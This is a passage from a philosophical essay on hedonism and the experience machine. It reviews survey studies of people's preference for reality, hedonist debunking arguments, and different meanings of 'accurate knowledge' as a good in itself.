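The figure of 13 per cent choosing reality comes from the prison version alone, where 3 of 24 students wanted to leave. Writers often quote it as the answer to the reversed question in general. Status quo bias is not needed to explain why people prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, and a pluralist who thought reality very valuable might make the same choice.

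The Monaco version is better evidence, because students who could have had wealth, art and reality together still split evenly between leaving and staying. When the life outside was merely unfamiliar, 59 per cent chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that it would be wrong to take the usual reaction to Nozick's machine as evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this view, adds risk aversion as a further explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

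The results do not support so strong a conclusion. With only 24 students, an even split is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Reversing the case also leaves a bias, now in favour of the machine, because the machine is what people are used to. If people cared only about keeping what was familiar, nearly all of them should have stayed, but about four in ten chose to leave for a life they knew only to be real and very different. Some may have been curious, but others probably wanted the real life because it was real.

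### Smith's objections

In 2011 Basil Smith criticized De Brigard's experiments for their small samples, their reliance on students and the lack of information about how De Brigard ran them. The reliance on students turned out to matter less than it might have, because a majority also chose to stay in the machine when Smith put a similar question to people of various backgrounds in two countries. In Smith's study 71 per cent stayed, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's. Weijers thinks most of the difference comes from Smith's wording, which put more emphasis on having to start life again outside.

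Smith also doubted that any survey could settle the matter, because someone filling in a form doesn't feel what a person facing the real choice would feel. That would be a serious problem for predicting how many people would buy a machine. But according to the encyclopedia, a calm answer may be better than a frightened one for judging what makes a life good.

Smith's most damaging objection is that a student who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story loses every friend and relative they have ever known, whereas Nozick's machine might let its user go on seeming to live among the same people. Students who stayed may therefore have wanted to keep their families, even simulated ones, rather than to avoid change. Weijers accepts that this probably makes the bias against change look larger than it is, but thinks some of it remains.

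Smith tried to remove the problem with a version in which the people from the machine also exist outside it. But then people give up nothing by choosing reality, which brings back the freebie problem.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers wanted a case that favoured neither side. A stranger named Boris discovers that scientists have been switching him between an experience machine and reality all his life, so that he has spent half of it in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. The student has to say which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

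About 55 per cent of the 77 students chose the machine. In a group this small, such a narrow majority could easily be due to chance, so it is safest to say that opinion was divided. The share was still much higher than the 16 per cent who accepted Nozick's offer.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks this gap of about 40 percentage points into steps. Removing irrelevant details while still asking people to choose for themselves raised support for the machine by 16 points. Asking them to choose for a stranger added 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent equal time in the machine and in reality added another 12. Only the last change directly addresses what the person is used to. Choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives, but even if we attribute both of these increases to status quo bias, that bias explains only 24 of the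 40 points.

By 2018 Weijers suspected that some of those points reflected relationships, as Smith had argued. He offered 140 American volunteers, recruited online, a place in a one-person machine where they would meet improved versions of their favourite people but nobody real. This time 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 volunteers that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and that they would never be in contact with them again, whatever they chose. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

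Much of what people want from reality, then, seems to be the particular people in it. This fits Bramble's suggestion that many of us would go into a machine with our friends. It also goes further, because Weijers's volunteers would not be joining theirs. Still, 32 per cent preferred a reality without anyone they loved to a happy life among copies. Learning that all their friends have accepted also gives people a reason to think well of the machine, so relationships may not explain the whole increase.

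The answers may also depend on who is asked. In the first of these surveys, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

### When the machine is no more pleasant

Respondents split evenly over Boris, but those who chose the machine were not necessarily hedonists. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Cosker-Rowland points out that the machine offered Boris far more pleasure than reality did, so a pluralist could have chosen it too. De Brigard's students answered as such a pluralist might. When their real life was in prison, 87 per cent stayed in the machine, but only 50 per cent did when it was in Monaco. If the unpleasantness of prison made the difference, they were weighing reality against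 pleasure.

Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. He has had half of his best experiences in each, the machine is safe, and he will live equally long either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or had thought, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

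The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist ought to answer. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake severely undermines the study. It is a real fault, but the written explanations partly make up for it. Only one of the 73 said that the two choices would be equally good, and most described reality as mattering in itself. If many respondents had been indifferent, we would also expect them to have divided about equally between the boxes.

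The missing box makes it impossible to estimate how much these people valued reality. Somebody who thinks it matters a great deal and somebody who thinks it might matter slightly would both tick "real life". Because choosing the real life meant giving up nothing, some of the 73 may also have chosen it as a precaution.

### Pleasure without an illusion

We can learn only a little about wireheading from a survey about illusions, because a wirehead need not be deceived about anything. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked about a closer case, a pill that greatly improves how people feel but leaves their perception of the world unchanged. In their study, 53 per cent accepted the pill, compared with 29 per cent who accepted a short version of Nozick's machine.

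Someone who took the pill would be much like our wired scholar, with all their knowledge and a great deal of pleasure unrelated to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill and the machine aren't comparable, because the pill makes people choose between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, not between pleasure and reality. That difference is a drawback in a study of the machine, but it is useful here. Nearly half the respondents turned down extra pleasure even though they would have kept all their knowledge. Valuing accurate knowledge can't explain those refusals, unless people feared that constant bliss would cloud their judgment. The increase from 29 to 53 per cent is harder to interpret, because swallowing a pill is also far more familiar than floating in a tank.

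Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, removes much more from the scenario. Inglis argues that Nozick's machine and its variants are poor tests of hedonism because they offer a rich life as well as pleasure. The user can study philosophy, look for truth and make beautiful things, so a person who cares about all of these might still plug in. Some earlier surveys found majorities in favour of a machine, but those majorities may have liked the life on offer without thinking that pleasure was the only good thing in it.

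Inglis's alternative, the Universal Pure Pleasure Machine, gives everyone pleasure and nothing else, so no one has false beliefs about an imaginary marriage or career. It is the closest to a world of wireheads of all the scenarios that researchers have put to the public here. Respondents widely rejected it, and Inglis takes this as support for Nozick's assumption that most people find hedonism unsatisfying.

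However, the scenario is about a whole world rather than one person's life. A hedonist about well-being could think every inhabitant would be extremely well off and still reject that world, for example because it lacked justice or beauty. Others may have rejected it because it sounds like the end of humanity. The paper's subtitle, "Suicide or nirvana?", suggests both views. Accepting the scenario also meant giving up everything familiar at once, so status quo bias could have influenced respondents' answers. Since nobody has felt pleasure of this kind, they may have pictured something closer to a long sedation.

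So someone who rejected the scenario may still be a hedonist about well-being. But these doubts don't make it likely that most people would welcome the pure-pleasure world on reflection. It is also hard to tell what people who rejected the scenario thought was missing, since it lacks love, action, variety and any sense of a life going on, as well as knowledge.

### Paying for a truth that nobody will discover

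All these surveys are about imaginary technology, and respondents give up nothing by answering. *Red or Blue Pill*, by the economists Arrieta and Bolte (2023), is a registered plan for an experiment with real books and money. Participants would choose on behalf of another participant, called Alex in the plan. He would receive two economics books containing either handwritten notes to him from their authors, Paul Milgrom and Al Roth, or fake notes that neither he nor anybody else could tell from real ones. Alex prefers the real notes. He would also get a surprise bonus, and participants would decide how much of it to take away in exchange for giving him the real notes.

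They decide once for a case where Alex will learn which notes he has and once for a case where he never will. In the second case, the choice of notes can't affect his beliefs or how he feels. On any mental-state theory, the real notes then don't benefit him, so it would be a mistake to give up even a dollar of his bonus for them.

Suppose a participant would give up $10 for the real notes if Alex will find out. If she would also give up $10 when he won't find out, she treats his welfare as independent of what he believes. If she would give up nothing in that case, she treats it as depending only on his beliefs. If she would give up $4, she treats it as depending partly on his beliefs and partly on whether the notes are real.

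In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 per cent of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs and 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality. Together, these 71 per cent gave some weight to how things really were. Another 22 per cent treated welfare as determined by beliefs alone, as a mental-state theorist would.

The experiment also bears on accurate belief, which is not the same as reality. Alex could have the real notes and wrongly think they were fake. Of the 1,500 participants in the plan, 1,000 were to make choices for an Alex whose expectations the experimenters varied. To see how this separates the two values, let *r* be what the real notes are worth to Alex in themselves and *a* what it is worth to him to be right about them. Then the gain from giving him real notes instead of fakes is

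*r* + *a*, if he is sure that they are real;

*r* − *a*, if he is sure that they are fake.

In the second case the real notes make his belief false, so he loses *a*. A participant who would give up $12 in the first case and $8 in the second values the notes at $10 and accuracy at $2. These amounts are invented, but Arrieta Zefferino reports that the average participant valued accurate beliefs.

This experiment comes closest to testing the proposal that knowledge is good in itself, and it gives that proposal only partial support. The largest group, the 42 per cent, thought that Alex was better off with the real notes whatever he believed, so in their view being right about them added nothing. They disagree with hedonists, but a desire theorist could explain their answers just as well, since Alex gets what he wants. Other participants did value accuracy, but about something Alex cared about,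 so it doesn't follow that they would value his knowing a fact he doesn't care about, such as how many ants live in his garden.

Arrieta and Bolte assume that people choose for Alex as they would for themselves, which may not be true. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) found that participants most often became more cautious about risk and less patient when they chose for someone else. Their experiment wasn't about truth, so it doesn't overturn Arrieta and Bolte's result, but it makes the assumption less safe. Some of Arrieta and Bolte's participants may also have paid for the real notes because they disliked helping to fool Alex, not because they thought he would be better off.

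### Reality, bliss and accurate belief

The acceptance rates from these studies are easier to understand beside what people had to give up.

| Study | The pleasant option | What it costs | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 machine | Reality, relationships and a familiar life | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of the machine | Reality, relationships and a familiar life | 29% |
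| Weijers, 2018 | A machine for one person | Reality, relationships and a familiar life | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | Reality and a familiar life | 68% |
| Weijers | A machine for Boris | Reality | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | Feelings that suit the situation | 53% |
| Inglis | Pure pleasure for everyone | Everything except pleasure | Widely rejected |

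The samples and questions differ too much for small gaps between the rows to mean anything. The large gaps suggest that most people value reality, but that many would give it up for enough pleasure, especially if they didn't have to leave anyone behind. We would expect this if most people were pluralists who disagreed about how much weight to give each value. It is harder to reconcile with Nozick's view that hardly anyone would plug in, or with De Brigard's view that reality doesn't matter to people at all.

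Respondents widely rejected pure pleasure, which deceives nobody, while majorities chose some of the experience machines despite the illusion involved. If people objected mainly to deception, they should have preferred pure pleasure to the machines. They probably want a life with people, projects and events in it, and will accept some false beliefs to have one. A theory that penalized false belief and otherwise counted only pleasure would therefore miss most of what they dislike about wireheading.

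It is less clear whether people would think knowledge itself a large improvement. Arrieta and Bolte's participants judged how much it was worth for one man to be right about two books, and the people who took Hindriks and Douven's pill kept all the knowledge they had. Neither study asked anyone to compare a wirehead who has only pleasure with one who also has a scholar's knowledge. If both had equal pleasure and neither was deceived, that comparison would show whether people think a wirehead gains anything by knowing more.

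## How hedonists explain the preference for reality

Some people still prefer reality after they have accepted every detail of the thought experiment, set aside concern for their families and allowed for their attachment to the life they know. Hedonists usually defend their theory with a debunking explanation of why we would have this preference even if contact with reality were worth nothing in itself. Such an explanation doesn't have to make the preference look silly.

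### A preference that outlives its usefulness

The truth is so useful for getting pleasure that we may come to value it for itself. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) develops this explanation from two older ideas. One, from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is that experience teaches us to want for its own sake whatever regularly makes us happy. Someone might take up philosophy for pleasure and continue for some time after the pleasure has stopped. The other, Henry Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism," is that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in something else.

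Experience strengthens our desire to know how things really are, because deception usually ends in suffering, and weakens our desire for pleasure alone, because chasing pleasure directly usually fails. Our intuitions about good lives follow these desires, so we recoil when someone describes the machine to us. But in the machine, illusion never leads to suffering, and aiming straight at pleasure works perfectly. Silverstein concludes that the intuition is reliable in ordinary life but goes wrong here because the case is so unlike the ones that formed it.

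In a draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Roger Crisp (2003) similarly suggests that among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, those who achieved more would have won esteem and a larger share of the food. He treats understanding as a kind of achievement. He also compares the value we put on understanding to a moral rule such as the one against lying. A utilitarian can think that we should follow the rule because doing so usually has the best results. Likewise, a hedonist can think that seeking the truth is usually the best way to a pleasant life.

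Bramble objects that even if experience has taught me to want contact with reality, hedonists still need to explain how this desire makes me feel that such contact is good for a complete stranger. He also offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. His own argument that people often misread their feelings weakens this testimony.

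The origin of a value doesn't settle whether it is correct. A child who practises the piano to earn sweets may come to hear what is good in the music. Silverstein, following Mill, compares our attachment to truth with that of people who come to love money for itself after years of finding it useful. Most of us think these people have made a mistake, and perhaps we have made the same one about truth. But we expect even a miser to find the attachment foolish on learning that nobody will ever be able to spend the money again, whereas many people go on caring about the truth after hearing that it will never affect how anyone feels.

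Silverstein goes further and argues that if all our desires lead back to happiness, this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for us in itself. But in a footnote he allows that happiness may explain much about our desires without being the source of all of them, which removes much of the coincidence. Conditioning already explains the rest. If rewarding a desire strengthens it, the desires that survive will tend to be ones that brought happiness, whatever is really valuable. Silverstein's reasoning would also let us trace our desires back a step further, to the natural selection that gave us our capacity for happiness, and conclude that only having descendants is good for us.

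### Worries that a stipulation leaves in place

Nozick tells his readers to ignore practical worries about the machine. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, replies that we can agree that the machine never fails and still feel the unease that any real machine would warrant. Because we can't tell what causes an intuition just by having it, we may mistake this unease for insight into the value of reality. Rawlette proposes describing the concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant, and suggests that our feelings about the machine may then become less negative.

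Silverstein, though also a hedonist, thinks this worry is easy to deal with. If we can imagine the machine, he says, we can imagine that it works, and we could let people try it before they commit. He thinks most of us would still refuse. The surveys partly support both views, since acceptance rose when Weijers changed the details, but a large minority still chose reality for Boris.

Rawlette's suggestion is weakest when we judge finished lives, such as those of the twins Molly and Polly. Someone who still thinks Molly had the better life could be carrying over a fear from ordinary cases, but a hedonist would have to say which fear and why it persists when both lives are over.

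Rawlette adds that hedonism may recommend treating things other than pleasure as ends. If people who love the truth for its own sake enjoy their lives more, a hedonist should want us to love it that way, and should expect us to have the intuition that truth is valuable in itself. Many people could therefore find hedonism hard to believe even if it were true.

### Good for someone, or merely admirable

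A third possibility is that the intuition is sound but isn't about well-being. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's worry, for example, is about the good that a real life does for others. Silverstein accepts that Nozick removes this moral concern by letting everyone plug in, but points out that other kinds of value remain. A life in a tank is ugly, and it leaves human abilities unused. We may mistake these failings for a loss to the person in the tank. James Griffin insists that he prefers reality because it would make "a better life for me to live", but Silverstein doubts that anyone can so confidently separate judgments about well-being from judgments about other kinds of value.

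In other cases, people do separate admiring a life from thinking it was good for the person who lived it. Few people think Vincent van Gogh must have been well off because he produced great paintings. And in Shelly Kagan's story of the two businessmen, the deceived man may have worked as hard and behaved as well as the other. He lacked the love of his wife and children, but being loved is hardly an accomplishment. If his life still seems worse for him, admiration can't be the whole explanation.

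This explanation also has a drawback that depends on the form of hedonism. A hedonist about well-being can say that the wirehead's life is ugly and wasteful, and that these are real defects, though not *for* the wirehead. A hedonist about value can't say this, and has to explain our concern for beauty and human excellence as a further mistake.

### Accepting the result

Hedonists can also say that the intuition is just false. Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, defends a version of the theory that makes the disagreement with Nozick especially plain. At each moment a person is at some "hedonic level", which is how their whole experience feels to them at that moment. It is more like a mood than like being pleased about something. If *h*(*t*) is the level at time *t*, a person's well-being over a day is the area under the curve, with any stretch below zero counting against it:

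*W* = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*.

Tännsjö describes a day on which his hedonic level falls when a car hits a child near his office and he holds her until the ambulance comes. Later he telephones the hospital, learns that she has no serious injury, and gives a successful lecture. If the hospital had confused her with another patient, and she had died without his ever finding out, the curve of his hedonic level would have had the same shape. On this theory, the day would therefore have been just as good for him. Tännsjö is not inclined to abandon hedonism, and someone who accepts his formula has to reject both the intuition about the machine and the one about the telephone call.

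Crisp accepts an even less comfortable result. He imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster much like McTaggart's, which will live as long as the soul likes. A hedonist might answer, as Mill would, that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could match Haydn's. The angel in charge then offers to give the oyster overwhelming desires for its own sensations, so that it enjoys them enormously, which makes it close to a bare wirehead. Crisp was working at the time with a theory on which an experience is more enjoyable the more we desire it, and he says the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and call the oyster's life better.

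There is nothing inconsistent about accepting these results. Whether it is reasonable depends on how strong the case for hedonism is, and debunking explanations don't add to that case. Suppose that someone starts out thinking hedonism 50 per cent likely. She expects a 90 per cent chance of having the intuition against the machine if reality matters in itself, and only a 20 per cent chance if hedonism is true. When she finds that she has it, her confidence in hedonism should fall to

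(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent.

If a debunking explanation then persuades her that the intuition had an 80 per cent chance of arising even if hedonism is true, the same calculation puts her confidence in hedonism at 47 per cent. Even a perfect explanation, which raised that chance to 90 per cent, would only bring her confidence back to 50 per cent. To go higher, she needs a reason to believe that pleasure is the only good.

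### Why the explanation should spare pleasure

Evolution explains our attachment to pleasure at least as well as our attachment to truth. Animals that enjoyed food and sex, and hated injury, left more descendants than animals that didn't. If the belief that understanding is good for us is discredited because it arose from being useful, the belief that pleasure is good for us seems to be discredited too. Bramble presses a version of this symmetry objection when he asks Silverstein and Crisp which intuitions about well-being are left, since any theory of well-being has to start from some.

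Crisp foresaw this problem and replies that the value of pleasure depends less on other people's opinions, because some cultures have cared little for individual achievement, while all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. But seeking pleasure is still an adaptation, even if it is older and more widespread than seeking achievement. If natural selection made us seek pleasure, we should expect everyone to seek it whether or not it is good.

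He also argues that achievement and understanding lose their importance from a God's-eye view, but enjoyment doesn't. Even Einstein's understanding is nothing compared with omniscience, and if we were all as clever as Einstein, we might not think much of such understanding. This is a reason not to prize knowledge as a mark of distinction. But 10 units of pleasure don't become worthless when we learn that a wirehead has 100, and a little understanding may likewise be worth having even though God has more.

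Katz (2008) thinks that science could weaken the case for hedonism by showing that our habit of citing pleasure as a reason is a recent adaptation, a shared story that helps groups cooperate. Science could also strengthen the case by showing that our judgments respond to something deep in our biology that is plausibly a source of real reasons. Even then, we would have to explain how a fact about our biology could be a reason for anything.

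### Knowing the goodness of pleasure directly

Rawlette answers that we feel the goodness of pleasure, so we don't have to infer it from our attachment to pleasure. In her précis of *The Feeling of Value*, she asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". According to Rawlette, these feelings give us our concept of intrinsic value. If we had never had them, we might still want things, but we wouldn't know what it means for something to be worth wanting. If she is right, the symmetry objection doesn't apply to pleasure, because natural selection would have given us an experience that really is good, apart from any use it has.

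Rawlette cites evidence that the badness of pain is a feeling, distinct from the other sensations that come with it. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel the sensation but it no longer feels bad. The surgeon Paul Brand gave gloves and socks with sensors to leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned them when they were injuring themselves, but the patients ignored the warnings. Brand's team then built a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that an effective warning has to feel bad. The case shows that pain moves people in a way that information doesn't, but a sceptic will say that being moved to avoid something is different from having a reason to avoid it.

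G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is the classic objection to defining goodness as pleasure. We can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. In her view, a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, and as good as an equal pleasure taken in nursing an injured bird, but it is bad overall because a disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm. When we ask whether a pleasure is good, we may be asking about its effects. But if someone said that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that they didn't know what "pleasant" meant.

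In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith grants that we have direct access to our own experiences and that pleasure has a distinctive feel, but he denies that this lets us know pleasure is good. His argument is a dilemma. If value is something over and above the natural facts, where "natural" covers everything descriptive, including how experiences feel, then experiencing pleasure acquaints us with one more natural fact, and we still need some other way of learning that it is good. If there is such a way, people who value knowledge or autonomy can appeal to it too. If value is instead a natural property, we have to work out which property our word "good" picks out, and we can't learn that just by feeling pleasure, however vividly.

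Rawlette takes the second option, and would say that the scientist's list does this, since "good" is the only word that fits the feeling. But then her argument depends on a claim about what "good" means, and people who disagree with her have the same feelings and use the same word.

To show what such a theory has to explain away, Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist close to a great discovery, who has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine. A neighbour who has become a hedonist kidnaps her, plugs her in, and leaves her family with an android that they can't tell from her. A witness is sure that this is wrong. His intuition is about her refusal, not about pleasure or even how well her life is going. A hedonist can say that the witness isn't directly acquainted with the value of autonomy, but Carlsmith's dilemma suggests that the witness is in no worse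 a position than someone who judges that a hot bath is good.

Even if we feel the goodness of pleasure, we can't conclude from the feeling alone that more pleasure is always better, that we should maximize it, or that nothing else is worth having. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, written as Sharon Hewitt), Rawlette argues that aiming at anything less than the greatest total balance of good over bad experience would arbitrarily ignore some of that goodness. This extends the argument from my own pleasure to everyone's. To rule out knowledge as a further good, she relies on defining "intrinsically good" as having the felt quality.

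Her own test of meaning counts against this part of the definition. It may be incoherent to say that pleasure is intrinsically bad in every way. But someone who says that Molly's life was better in itself than Polly's, though it felt no better, doesn't sound confused about the word "good". Hedonists understand this claim and think it is false. So acquaintance could at most show that pleasure is *a* good, which most pluralists already believe.

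### Fame after death

The experience requirement would do much more, if it is true. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble offers an argument for it that is meant to persuade people who don't already find it obvious:

1. If something could benefit or harm us without affecting our experiences, it could do so even after we were dead.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm us after we are dead.
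3. Therefore, nothing can benefit or harm us without affecting our experiences.

To support the second premise, Bramble points to artists such as Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who had lonely lives and despaired because almost nobody valued their work. After their deaths they became enormously famous, as they had longed to be. Bramble argues that if events after death could benefit us, success on this scale would mean that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all. But we think their lives were that unfortunate, and that missing the success is part of the tragedy.

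An obvious reply is that fame may have helped Van Gogh, but not enough to make his life good. If his life was worth −40 and his later fame added 15, the total would still be −25. Bramble concedes in a footnote that this possibility keeps his argument from being decisive, but he can't think of a principled reason why benefits after death should always be slight. The reply only requires that the benefit be smaller than the misery. A desire theorist can say that Van Gogh also wanted company, health and peace of mind, and that fame gave him none of these.

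To defend the first premise, Bramble asks why it should matter whether we are alive if a benefit doesn't depend on our experiences. This question is hard for anyone who thinks fame is good for us, since fame can grow for centuries after death. It is much easier for someone who values knowledge. Dead people don't know anything, so the good of knowing ends at death even if it doesn't depend on experience. People in dreamless sleep, for example, still know their own names although they experience nothing. The first premise is therefore doubtful for knowledge, which is the good a pluralist might want to add.

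Kraut (2024) would answer that knowledge we aren't using does us no good. He thinks we should say that intellectual exploration makes a life go well, because exploring is an experience and we have little of it while asleep. This supports the experience requirement, but not the further step to hedonism. Bramble assumes that if benefits consist in changes to our experiences, they consist in changes to our pleasures and pains, but Kraut denies this.

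Many hedonists can't use the requirement either. On attitudinal accounts, a sensation can become a pleasure just because I start to want it, even if nothing about how I feel changes. My well-being would then change even though my life felt the same from the inside. Bramble concludes that to rely on the requirement, hedonists have to treat pleasure as a felt quality.

If the requirement is true, accuracy can't benefit the knower in a way the knower never feels. The wired scholar is then no better off than a double whose experiences are identical but whose theories are all false. Saying that knowledge benefits only people who enjoy it doesn't avoid this problem. Bramble considers a theory on which we benefit from pleasure and fame together, and points out that someone could lose the fame without noticing, which would be a harm that made no difference to their experience. Similarly, a theory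 that someone enjoys could become false without their noticing.

A weaker condition would have the same consequence. In *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* (1999), Kawall describes theories on which only what enters our mental lives can affect our well-being, where mental lives include beliefs and character traits as well as feelings. On such a theory, the scholar's beliefs could contribute to well-being even while the scholar slept, but their truth still couldn't, because it depends on the world outside the scholar's mind.

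Both conditions concern only what is good *for* someone. A person could accept either and still hold that the universe is better if somebody understands the stars, even if this understanding makes nobody better off.

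## Accurate knowledge as a good in itself

"Accurate knowledge of reality" can mean at least six things, some of which a wirehead can have very easily, so whether it is good in itself may depend on which we mean. Avoiding error, for example, is different from understanding, since a stone is never wrong about the stars but nobody would say that it understands them.

### Six things it could mean

The weakest standard is having no false beliefs. The bare wirehead meets it by having no beliefs about the world, and the informed wirehead meets it if her few beliefs are true. The wired scholar and people leading ordinary lives don't meet it, because anyone who believes a great deal will be wrong about something. If avoiding error were all that mattered, the bare wirehead's mind would be better than the scholar's.

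We could look instead at the share of a person's beliefs that are true. Suppose an ordinary person has 1,000 beliefs and 900 of them, or 90 per cent, are true. If the informed wirehead has only two beliefs, that a current is running through her brain and that it causes her pleasure, her share is 100 per cent. The bare wirehead has no beliefs, so her share is undefined. By this standard, people could improve their minds by forgetting the beliefs they were least sure of.

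Counting true beliefs avoids that result. The ordinary person has 900, the informed wirehead 2 and the bare wirehead none. But we then have to decide how to count false beliefs. If each cancels a true one, the ordinary person scores 900 − 100 = 800, while a machine user with 100 true beliefs and 900 false ones scores −800, below the bare wirehead's zero. Philosophers disagree about whether false beliefs should count against someone. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, contrasts Shelly Kagan, who thinks false beliefs are bad for us, with Thomas Hurka, who thinks a false belief is no worse than having no belief on the subject, unless it is also unjustified.

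Knowledge requires more than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the question of what makes knowledge more valuable than mere true belief back to Plato's *Meno*. Suppose Polly, in her machine, seems to see rain, and by coincidence it is raining outside the laboratory. Her belief that it is raining is true, and her evidence seems as good as anyone's, but she doesn't know that it is raining. Hurka (2024), in a lecture at Oxford, holds that we know something only if the fact itself helps to explain why we are justified in believing it. Polly doesn't meet this condition, because the rain outside doesn't help to explain her evidence.

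Understanding means seeing how facts depend on one another. Someone who understands a car engine can work out what would have happened if the choke had opened fully. A wired scholar who had memorized an encyclopedia might know a great deal without understanding much of it.

Contact with real things and people is also different from knowledge. A baby in its mother's arms has plenty of contact but hardly any knowledge, and an astronomer may know what a star is made of without going near it. The wired scholar could have learned everything from books without meeting anyone.

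| Case | No false beliefs | High share of true beliefs | Many true beliefs | Justified knowledge | Understanding | Contact with real things and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Experience-machine life | No | No | No | Little | Depends on what the machine teaches | No |
| The same life lived in reality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
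| Bare wirehead | Yes | No share to measure | No | None | None | No |
| Informed wirehead | Yes | Yes | No | A little | Hardly any | No |
| Wired scholar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably a lot | Not necessarily |

Someone who believes almost nothing can easily avoid error and hold mostly true beliefs, so anyone who wants to use the value of accuracy as an objection to wireheading needs one of the last four standards.

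### The life of a jellyfish

The oldest argument of this kind is about someone very like the bare wirehead. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then removes intelligence, memory, knowledge and true opinion from that life. Without them, he argues, Protarchus could not know whether he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures or predict future ones. He would be living like a lowly sea creature rather than a man. This leaves Protarchus speechless. He also rejects the opposite life, which has complete knowledge and memory but no pleasure or pain.

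It is less clear that Socrates has shown knowledge to be good in itself. Everything he says Protarchus would miss has to do with pleasure. Memory and foresight let us enjoy the past and the future as well as the present, so a hedonist can say that Protarchus wants them for the pleasure they bring. If his life already contains the greatest pleasures, he doesn't need memory or foresight.

O'Reilly, in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, interprets the argument differently. Translators often call the creature a mollusc or an oyster, but she thinks it is a jellyfish, which Aristotle considered only slightly different from a plant. In the *Timaeus*, Plato describes pleasure as beginning with a change in one part of the body, and the animal feels it only if the change reaches its mind. On O'Reilly's reading, the life Protarchus chose would contain almost no felt pleasure because a jellyfish has no mind,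 and Plato is refuting the idea that a life without thought could be the most pleasant one.

If she is right, Plato's argument casts doubt on whether the bare wirehead has 100 units of pleasure, but not on the claim that only pleasure is good. An engineer could meet the objection by leaving the wirehead enough of a mind to notice its own pleasure. Heathwood's account already requires this, because it holds that pleasure involves a belief. Neither reading gives us a reason to teach the wirehead about anything else, such as physics.

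### Ross's two worlds and Moore's wholes

W. D. Ross offers a more direct argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagines two states of the universe with equal virtue, equal pleasure and the same allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, but in one of them people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this one is better. Since both contain equal pleasure, the enjoyment of understanding can't explain the judgment.

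We could similarly compare a world of wired scholars with a world of equally many bare wireheads, supposing that the two groups are equally virtuous. Everyone in both worlds has 100 units of pleasure, but only the scholars understand anything. This comparison has the same freebie problem as the one between Molly and Polly, and it also leaves open how much the understanding is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought knowledge was better than pleasure only when it fulfilled, to some extent, a desire for knowledge, which he regarded as a virtuous desire.

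G. E. Moore thought that knowledge is valuable mainly as part of a larger whole. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that by far the best things we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. Enjoying a beautiful landscape involves perceiving its beautiful qualities and responding with a fitting emotion, and it is much better if we also believe, correctly, that the landscape exists. Moore thinks each of these parts has hardly any value alone, but together they form a whole that has a great deal. He describes knowledge as "having little or no value by itself" but also as "an absolutely essential constituent in the highest goods".

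To support this, Moore compares three people who have the same perception of a beautiful thing and the same emotion, but different beliefs about it. He ranks the person who rightly believes the thing is real first, the person who merely imagines it, as we do when we read a poem, second, and the person who wrongly believes it is real last.

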